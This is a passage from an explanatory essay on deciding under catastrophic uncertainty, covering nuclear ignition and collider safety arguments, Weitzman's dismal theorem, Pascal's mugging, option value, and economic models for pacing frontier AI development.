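The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even then, they found that more energy would be lost than gained, though at very high temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. They also argued that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature, and that if a much larger one did, another process would drain away more of the energy. They still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

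Pessimistic assumptions protect against errors in the quantities scientists have considered, but not against a process they have left out. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman.

According to a 1959 magazine article that Nautilus describes, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would let the work proceed only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. If the calculations had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.3 percent to meet that limit. The separate physical barriers make such a low chance easier to believe, since the calculations would probably not be wrong about all of them because of one mistake. But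 secrecy made any mistakes harder to find. The report remained classified until 1973, and Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to catch errors.

### Particle colliders

Critics of particle colliders have worried about three kinds of disaster. A collision might tip empty space into a more stable state in which life could not exist. It might create "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a black hole that swallows the Earth. Physicists have usually answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar or more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

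In 1999 a group of physicists used a version of this argument to assess the risk of strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. They put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

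The safety case had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. But when they corrected for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. Ord and colleagues rightly cite the episode as proof that experts can miss a serious flaw, but it also shows that finding a flaw doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

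The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva relied on several arguments instead of one long chain. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who studied the black hole risk in 2008, argued in three stages:

1. Any black holes should evaporate almost at once, on several different physical theories.
2. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped those made by cosmic rays, and its survival would count as evidence that they are harmless.
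3. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

All three stages would have to fail for the danger to be real. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They are not fully independent, since the same two people wrote them and they all rely on modern physics, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

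Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper rightly objects that an error in the argument is far more likely than that. The figure may be correct if the physics argument is sound, but it can't be anyone's total probability of disaster.

Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument, and said that the safety report should not be the last word. They were right to ask for the argument, but it may be easier to supply than they suggest. Even if the report were mistaken, disaster would still require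 black holes to form, survive, lose their charge and grow quickly while leaving the stars intact.

### How an uncertain spread produces a fat tail

Scientists have established the basic mechanism of climate change but not how severe it could be. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Cai reports that in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C. It put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C, meaning there is about a 66 percent chance that the true value falls within it. In 2007, the likely range was 2 to 4.5°C.

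The upper end of the warming range is hard to estimate because of feedbacks, in which warming causes more warming. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) uses a simple formula for them. Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. With a feedback strength of *g*, it causes 1.2/(1 − *g*), so a *g* of 0.6 gives 3°C. One estimate is that greenhouse gases released by warming soils and oceans add 0.067 to *g*, which would raise the warming to 3.6°C. If *g* is already 0.828, which gives 7°C, the same addition raises the warming to about 11.5°C. A small uncertainty about feedbacks therefore changes the warming estimate much more at the top of the range than in the middle.

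Weitzman averaged 22 studies, allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, and estimated a 5 percent chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it would exceed 20°C. He treated all the studies as equally credible and admitted that his figures were not hard science, so they are better evidence of his concerns than of the actual probabilities.

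His theory concerns fat tails, where the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. If its standard deviation is 1, the chance of a result more than 5 below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Now suppose the standard deviation is unknown and equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.32. The overall variance is the same, but the chance of a result that low is about 1 in 25,000, well over a hundred times higher.

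If the standard deviation has only two possible values, the tail is still technically thin far enough out. The tail becomes fat when nobody can set an upper limit on the standard deviation. More data make very large values less credible but never rule them out, because extreme events are too rare to observe many of them.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman showed what such a tail does to the usual economic calculation. In a simple version, the steps are:

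1. Set consumption today at 1, and let *C* be future consumption after climate damage. Let *Y* be the natural logarithm of *C*, so that *Y* is negative if people end up poorer.
2. Assume a standard utility function, under which one more unit of consumption is worth 1/*C*^η. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 4 times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1 percent of it.
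3. The amount people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future is β × E[exp(−η*Y*)], where E means the expected value and β discounts for time.
4. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation *s*, this equals β × exp(−ημ + η²*s*²/2), which is finite.
5. If people must estimate *s* from *n* observations, and cannot rule out large values beforehand, the normal distribution turns into a fat-tailed one called Student's *t*. Far from the average, its height shrinks in proportion to 1/|*Y*|^(*n* + *k*), where *k* stands for the strength of prior knowledge.
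6. As *Y* falls, exp(−η*Y*) grows exponentially, but the probability shrinks only as a power of *Y*. The exponential always wins in the end, so the expected value in step 3 is infinite, however large *n* is.

Weitzman's dismal theorem puts no upper limit on what people should pay to guarantee a little consumption in the worst futures. If damages rise steeply enough, the amount they would pay to avoid the uncertainty approaches everything they have. Weitzman did not conclude that anyone should spend that much.

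The theorem follows from Bayesian updating and ordinary expected utility, the methods that Savage's followers recommend. Unlike maxmin expected utility, it does not depend on a special rule for cautious people. Weitzman suggests that it may therefore be unnecessary to also assume ambiguity aversion in such cases.

But the infinity comes from very strange futures. Suppose η is 2 and *n* + *k* is 50. The exponential starts to grow faster than the probability shrinks only when consumption has fallen to roughly one seventy-billionth of its present level. If the world now consumes about $100 trillion a year, that would leave about $1,400 a year for the whole of humanity, and everyone would have died long before consumption fell that far.

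### What a cap on losses does

Weitzman knew this, so he put a floor under consumption, below which civilisation counts as having ended. The floor depends on λ, which measures how much consumption people would trade for a lower chance of that outcome. For an individual's own death, λ is roughly 100 times annual consumption. For the end of civilisation it should be much higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

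When η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and people would pay a share *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ) of their consumption to remove a probability *q* of the catastrophe. For a 0.5 percent chance, the results are:

| Value of λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percent | 33 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 83 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 percent | 98 percent |

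The cap removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. Weitzman saw this dependence as the real problem. It is also a more persuasive point than the theorem, because one can accept it without considering a world economy of $1,400 a serious possibility.

Nordhaus (2010), whose models of climate and the economy are among the most widely used, accepts that standard cost-benefit analysis fails when the theorem applies, but says that the theorem applies only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Step 5 of the derivation assumes that large values of *s* remain possible, with a probability that does not fall too quickly, and step 2 assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either assumption fails, the expected value can be finite.

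Robert Pindyck disputed the assumption in step 2, arguing that it makes little sense for an extra dollar to have unlimited value and that once its value has a ceiling, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. Suppose one future has a 5 percent chance of halving consumption and no chance of anything worse. With η at 2, the expected value of an extra dollar is 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. Another future has a 1 percent chance of halving consumption, a 0.1 percent chance of cutting it to a tenth and a 0.01 percent chance of cutting it to a hundredth, which gives an expected value of about 2.13. But if an extra dollar can never be worth more than 100 times its present value, the second figure falls to 1.14, slightly below the first. Antony Millner reviewed the criticisms of the theorem and also found those aimed at the utility function the strongest.

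These replies refute the claim that fat tails must dominate every calculation, but they do not establish which ceiling an analyst should use. Modellers sometimes choose one partly for mathematical convenience. One model that Cai helped to build keeps expected values finite by limiting the possible shocks to economic growth. By 2011, Weitzman himself was more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the formal theorem (Weitzman 2011).

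The formula for climate damage raises the same difficulty. Many models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + *aT*²), where *T* is the warming and *a* is a constant. Weitzman preferred exp(−*aT*²). If *a* is set in each formula so that 2.5°C of warming reduces consumption by 2.5 percent, both give a loss of 9 to 10 percent at 5°C. At 20°C, the first gives a loss of about 62 percent and the second about 80 percent. Evidence from mild warming can hardly distinguish between them. Weitzman later proposed a third formula, under which 6°C of warming would halve economic output, compared with a loss of about 13 percent under the first.

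A narrower range for climate sensitivity therefore settles only part of the dispute. Farber reports that the IPCC considers warming above its "very likely" range extremely unlikely but can't rule it out, and that it finds no robust range for global economic damage. Because a single figure would hide the assumption that produced it, an analyst can instead show how the recommended policy changes with the damage formula and the cap, or look for a policy that performs acceptably under many formulas and caps.

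### Must tiny probabilities of vast losses dictate every choice?

Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use secret powers to kill a billion people if he doesn't get it. His victim refuses because she thinks there is only one chance in a trillion trillion that he can do it. The stranger then threatens more and more deaths until the expected loss exceeds $10. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. As in the dismal theorem, the loss grows faster than its probability shrinks. The trick would fail if the probability the victim assigned to the threat fell at least as fast as the number of threatened deaths rose, but expected utility theory does not require that.

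*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection to its own principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability it needs to deserve attention. It answers that the objection is irrelevant to advanced AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is fair if those claims have some basis, but it leaves open what to do when the probabilities really are tiny.

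Bounding utility is one solution. If no outcome can be more than a million times as bad as losing $10, the victim can ignore any threat with a probability below one in a million. But losses beyond the bound then carry no extra weight. If the deaths of everyone alive reach the bound, losing all future generations as well doesn't make the outcome any worse, although Ord and colleagues think that loss may be the greatest part of the harm.

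Another solution is to ignore every probability below a threshold, as Compton reportedly did. Weitzman objects that this sets small and imprecise probabilities to exactly zero. It also lets people avoid the threshold by dividing a danger into pieces. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, every experiment falls below a threshold of 1 in a million, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000. Regulators can apply the threshold to the whole programme, though they must then decide what belongs to it. They should also apply it to the total probability of disaster, allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Otherwise, Mangano's 1 in 10⁴⁰ would fall below any realistic threshold.

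A probability isn't suspect just because it is small. Lottery operators can rely on probabilities below one in a million because they know how the draw works.

Under a plausibility test, such as Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat, there must be a credible way for the harm to happen. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows how it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel out, but only if they are exactly equal. If either option were more dangerous by even one part in 10³⁰, a large enough imagined loss would still decide the matter. It is more sensible to use the plausibility test to decide which harms to include in the calculation.

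The mugger's secret powers fail that test, but atmospheric ignition passed it because Teller could name the reaction and physicists knew it would release energy. This justified calculating the danger, and it would also have justified a second calculation by people trying to prove the first one wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend this for any comparable risk, with one team assessing the danger and another acting as devil's advocate, and they think such methods could often make errors far less likely. The work takes few enough resources that even someone who rejects Weitzman's 83 percent could agree to it.

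## Does uncertainty favour acting now or waiting for evidence?

Most rules for choosing under uncertainty treat a decision as a one-time choice. In practice, a regulator can often postpone a decision and may know more by the time she has to make it. Whether she should wait depends on which choices she could reverse later, what would be lost in the meantime, and where the new evidence would come from.

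### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when society should develop a natural area whose value is uncertain. Development is irreversible, but a society that waits can still develop the area later. They showed that if people expect to learn more, comparing only average costs and benefits favours development too often, even if society is risk-neutral. This comparison leaves out option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

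Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case full deployment also causes a single irreversible loss of 200. Before the second period, outside researchers will find out whether it is dangerous. Instead of deploying it fully, the regulator could run a pilot at one-tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the benefit and possible loss. The pilot would reveal whether the technology is dangerous even without the outside research.

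| Policy | Value at a 10 percent chance of danger | Value at any chance *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 200*p* |
| Wait for outside evidence, then deploy if safe | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 − 10*p* |
| Run the pilot, then deploy if safe | 1 − 2 + 9 = 8 | 11 − 30*p* |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

Deploying immediately is better than waiting for outside evidence only if the chance of danger is below 10/190, or about 5.3 percent. At 7 percent, deploying immediately is worth 6, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth 9.3. As with the flood wall, knowing the chance of danger only within a wide range can be enough to decide, since waiting is better at every chance from 6 to 40 percent.

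Waiting is valuable here only because she learns from it. If she learned nothing, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so she would do better to abandon the technology, and waiting would be worth nothing. Partial evidence gives waiting a value in between, such as 5.2 if the outside researchers could detect only four in five dangers.

The pilot is never the best policy when outside evidence is certain to arrive anyway. Without that evidence, it is the best policy whenever the chance of danger is between about 5.3 and 37 percent. But it works only if the danger shows up on a small scale. A pilot too small to set off the harm would yield its benefit of 1 but teach the policymaker nothing about the danger.

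### Precautions can be irreversible too

The same reasoning can favour delaying a precaution if the money spent on it can't be recovered. The town's flood wall costs $3 million and would protect against a 5 percent chance of a $100 million flood. Suppose a survey next year will show whether that flood is coming, and the chance of its coming before then is only 0.1 percent. Waiting then has an expected cost of about $250,000, compared with $3 million for building now. That includes $100,000 in expected flood damage and $150,000 for the 5 percent chance that the town has to build the wall after all.

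Climate policy has both kinds of irreversibility. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before the evidence is complete. But a country that replaces its power stations early can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. Irreversibility therefore doesn't automatically support precaution. An analyst has to compare how much harm each mistake would do and how long it would last. For the flood wall, waiting is attractive because the survey is quick and the danger in the meantime is small. With climate change, emissions accumulate during the wait, and much of the evidence may come from the warming itself.

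### When expected learning calls for more caution

In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when expecting better science should make people more careful today. In their model, people benefit from an activity that adds to a possible future harm, and they learn more about the harm before deciding how much of the activity to allow later. For a common family of utility functions, expecting to learn more justifies more precaution today if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

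For a utility function *u*, absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. Prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. If an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/*C*^η, where *C* is consumption, risk aversion is η/*C* and prudence is (η + 1)/*C*. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion when η < 1.

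A savings example shows why η matters. People can keep each unit they save for the future, or later invest it in a project with a 25 percent chance of quadrupling it and a 75 percent chance of losing it. Without further evidence they keep it, because the project returns no more than one unit on average. If they will learn whether the project succeeds before they have to invest, each unit saved has a 25 percent chance of becoming 4 units and otherwise stays at 1.

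Learning makes saving more productive, but it also makes people richer in the good case, where an extra unit is worth less to them. Overall, learning multiplies the value of a unit saved by 0.75 + 0.25 × 4^(1 − η). If η is 0.5, this is 1.25, so people should save more today. If η is 2, it is about 0.81, so they should save less. If η is 1, learning makes no difference.

Economists often use values of η above 1, including in climate models, and under the condition these values favour less precaution today. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites Gollier, Jullien and Treich among those who show that deep uncertainty about catastrophes warrants aggressive precaution, but does not mention the condition. The deploy-or-wait example satisfies it because the example counts every unit of benefit equally, so η is zero. When the condition fails, a separate irreversible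 loss can still justify restraint, but the fact that scientists will know more later does not justify it on its own.

### Learning about AI by waiting and by using it

Economists have recently applied these ideas to artificial intelligence, and their advice varies mainly with how they assume people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns just from the passage of time. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities.

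Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). Suppose μ starts at 10 percent and λ is 10 percent a year. After ten quiet years, μ is about 3.9 percent. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

extra output now > μ × λ × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (long-run loss from being stuck with it)

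This leads to slow adoption at first, which speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, if the damage would be large, a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one 1.2, and a disaster would cause annual damage equal to twice the new technology's output. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the old technology grows at 1 percent a year. If the new technology grows at 2 percent a year, the sector should adopt it once the probability of a disaster, μ, is below about 6.2 percent. If it grows at 4 percent, μ has to fall below about 2.8 percent.

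Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and moves more of the technology's benefits into the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the effect can reverse early on, when rapid growth quickly widens the new technology's lead over the old one. They also stress that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The link between capability and damage is especially important, because if more capable systems were also much better at preventing harm, the case for slower adoption would weaken.

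Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

The economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals problems sooner, and that the case is stronger if adoption is reversible. His conclusion fits the deploy-or-wait example, where the pilot is worth 8 and waiting is worth nothing if no outside evidence is coming. But the regulator would learn no more from deploying everywhere at once than from the pilot, and would put ten times as much at stake. Learning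 by use therefore supports enough adoption to reveal the harm, which may be much less than companies want.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator faces a company that may know more than she does and that gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. The company can expand the technology but never shrink it. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants, so she looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

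The regulator's answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand by each date, which she adjusts as evidence arrives. She sets the cap along the path she would choose if she controlled the expansion herself and had only her own information. She can't guarantee a better outcome than that path gives, because the company may know nothing she doesn't. If the company chooses to expand more slowly than the cap allows, it must have seen a reason for caution. Because the company is more willing to take the risk than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also good enough for society.

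This also explains why Koh and Sanguanmoo prefer a cap to a tax. A company that pays nothing below the limit stays as responsive as possible to what it learns. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result, with the best rule imposing no extra tax on research up to a hard quota. In the later paper, they also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to rewrite it partway through.

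The theorem establishes what kind of rule to use, but how high to set the limit still depends on the regulator's probabilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because AI systems had done no significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. These outcomes are weak evidence against the letter, since waiting can be the better policy even when immediate deployment turns out well nine times in ten, as in the deploy-or-wait example.

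### What a delay costs

People lose more by waiting if the technology could make them much richer or save their lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and that a year of life is initially worth 6 times a year's consumption. If η is 1, another year of growth adds 0.1 to the value of every later year. The expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of that value, which is 0.06 at first but rises as people become richer. The loss equals the gain after 40 years, so people should stop then, at a cumulative extinction risk of about 33 percent. If η is 2, they should stop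 after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the acceptable risk is much higher in either case, because people are then risking their lives for longer lives.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much society should give up to make AI safer. If Americans value a life at $10 million, close to the figure their government uses, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. The right amount also depends on how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

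*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates how much people could lose by delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. Under these assumptions, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

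This figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, and it assumes that a success extends everyone's life enormously. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom then considers the more realistic question of how long to wait for the technology to become safer. With the life expectancies he uses, each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year's delay. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by about a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 19 percent, which takes a little over nine years. After that, the deaths during each further year of waiting outweigh the reduction in risk.

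Bostrom finds that if safety progress is very slow, launching early can be best because waiting gains little. He also finds that very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. He expects the fastest progress soon after researchers have a system with general human-level ability to study. Under many of his assumptions, society should therefore develop such a system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, moving earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

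The result depends on leaving future generations out. If their lives count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of people now alive, and a long delay may be justified even though many of those people would die waiting. Bostrom acknowledges that extinction risk becomes central on that view and leaves it for later work. His paper gives a good reason to count the deaths that delay would cause, but a government should not use the 97 percent figure to decide how much risk to accept.

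### Proposals to pace AI development

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has turned the general case for delay into specific rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options for slowing the most advanced American companies. Three of them limit what companies do with their computing power, or compute, or which AI models they may use for research:

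- In a temporary pause, companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers with existing models.
- Under minimum shares, they would have to use, for example, 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- Under a lag, they could use AI for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.

The fourth option limits danger directly. Independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate each company's risk, and the government would require it to stay below a ceiling such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. (Here this means the risk that humanity permanently loses control to AI or dies out.)

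The group regards a risk ceiling as the best option if the assessors do their job well. Fixed shares of compute gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A ceiling would also reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design. However, the assessors would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. An auditor can check a share of compute much more easily than a risk estimate.

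The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate programming. Its members disagree about whether it should begin sooner. They also think American companies can't slow down indefinitely, because they estimate China would catch up in about a year if American frontier progress stopped.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A regulator who adopts these ideas promises to hold monthly risk below a ceiling and to prevent development from falling so far behind that a rival takes the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when the regulator can keep both promises. Gan assumes the regulator knows how fast compute will grow but not how productive safety research will be, meaning how much danger a month of it removes.

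His model follows one leading developer from the point where AI fully automates programming to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer uses 50 percent of its compute to improve its AI models, 5 percent to do safety research and 45 percent to serve customers, and its compute doubles every six months. Danger comes partly from operating a powerful AI model and partly from creating a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers in every later AI model.

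The danger at any moment is a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none has occurred yet. Gan sets a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows every stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late. Four steps show why the regulator can't promise both unless safety research is productive enough:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. To get this below the ceiling, researchers must reduce it by a factor of about 57.
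2. A reduction of that size takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At the productivity Gan takes as his baseline, with all compute going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The 18 months of normal development and the 12 months of permitted delay leave 30 months. If safety research has less than 17.2/30, or about 57 percent, of the baseline productivity, there isn't enough time.

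In general, with the natural logarithm written as ln, the condition is:

minimum productivity = ln(unprotected hazard ÷ ceiling) ÷ (fastest baseline learning per month × months available)

In the scenario this is 4.05 ÷ (0.236 × 30), or 0.57 again. Changing the schedule can't lower this figure, because every schedule requires the same knowledge by the end. A regulator who cannot rule out a productivity of 0.5 must therefore raise the ceiling, allow more delay, or admit that she may break one of the promises.

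The calculation gives only a minimum, because it leaves no compute for developing the AI. Gan also describes a policy that does develop it, which he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. Its compute quadruples over that year. It can then repeat its original 18-month development path with an eighth of its compute, because an eighth of the larger amount is half the original amount at every stage. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research.

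Every stage arrives exactly a year late, which still meets the deadline. The hazard stays low during the first year because the starting model is relatively safe. It then rises with the model's abilities, but the stock of safety knowledge grows too. The policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the baseline. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor show that none exists.

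Customers pay for this safety. Gan measures their loss as a share of the value of the AI services they would have received at full speed:

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Loss of five-year service value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling even at the baseline | None | 75 percent |
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13 percent | 8 percent at 0.69, 2 percent at the baseline |
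| Learn for 7.5 months, then use about 40 percent of compute for safety | 1 | 4.1 percent | 8 percent at the baseline |

With the 12-month policy, customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all of the first two years' service value. Their five-year loss is only 13 percent because services become much more valuable later. Under the shorter policy, they lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1 percent of the five-year value. The regulator could choose the shorter policy if she could establish that safety research is at least as productive as in the baseline. Measuring what safety research achieves therefore has option value, and she can begin measuring before she restricts anything.

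The ceiling alone does not keep the chance of catastrophe low. A developer that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would have about a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than in the full-speed scenario. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. A monthly limit that sounds strict can allow a large total risk over several years, so a regulator might do better to limit the total.

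### How far to trust the scenario

Gan's figures are illustrative, not estimates of the actual danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. Nobody has measured the baseline productivity of safety research, and Gan derives it from the same example. There, a good system of risk assessment reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month to produce the same result.

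Gan also cites much lower estimates, including surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance at 5 to 10 percent. He shows that his minimum productivities stay the same if he scales down the danger and the ceiling together. This makes the logic more general, but it doesn't show that a regulator facing a smaller danger should choose such a strict ceiling. The model also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts.

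How well early safety knowledge carries over to later models may matter even more. If half of it became useless as AI improved, learn-then-replay would need more than the baseline productivity. This is partly why Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom wants to pause once researchers have a highly capable system to study. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year's pause is right at the start. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the developer moves its research compute into safety for the year.

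Gan then tests assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge is also lost, the best start moves to about month 9, but waiting until then instead of pausing immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. In this scenario, whether the regulator pauses matters far more than exactly when, provided she doesn't wait until the last few months, when the models she would be holding in place are already dangerous.

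If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people spend longer with powerful systems that are no safer. In that case, minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and restricting companies to older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points. An early pause would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute would keep growing, so that the developer would later pass through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that haste itself adds no danger, which seems optimistic. Still, the value of a delay depends on what people do with it, so a regulator who wants more time should be able to explain what it is for.

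### Keeping the option usable

Competition can remove the benefit of waiting. In Tan's model of a race to build human-level AI, the winner gets nearly all the benefits and a catastrophe would ruin both sides. Suppose being first is worth 15 to a country, and whoever deploys has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that means a loss of 1,000 for each country. If a country expects its rival to deploy anyway, its expected loss is 100 if it waits and 85 if it goes first. It therefore goes first, although both countries would be better off if neither deployed. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change this choice, because the expected losses from waiting and from going first would rise by the same amount.

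This conclusion holds only if one country's restraint has no effect on the danger. If holding back allowed the rival to test more carefully, and so lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, it would save an expected 20, which is more than the prize is worth. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and sharing the winner's gains, so that coming second is less of a loss. He also cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation can be stable before a race begins if the feared harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Governments may therefore find it easier to reach an agreement early, when they have less evidence that they need one.

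Waiting also helps little if nobody can act on what they learn. In the deploy-or-wait example, waiting for evidence is worth 9 if the regulator always stops a technology that proves dangerous. If there is an even chance that political or commercial pressure will force her to deploy it anyway, waiting is worth 9 − 0.05 × 190 = −0.5, which is slightly worse than deploying at once.

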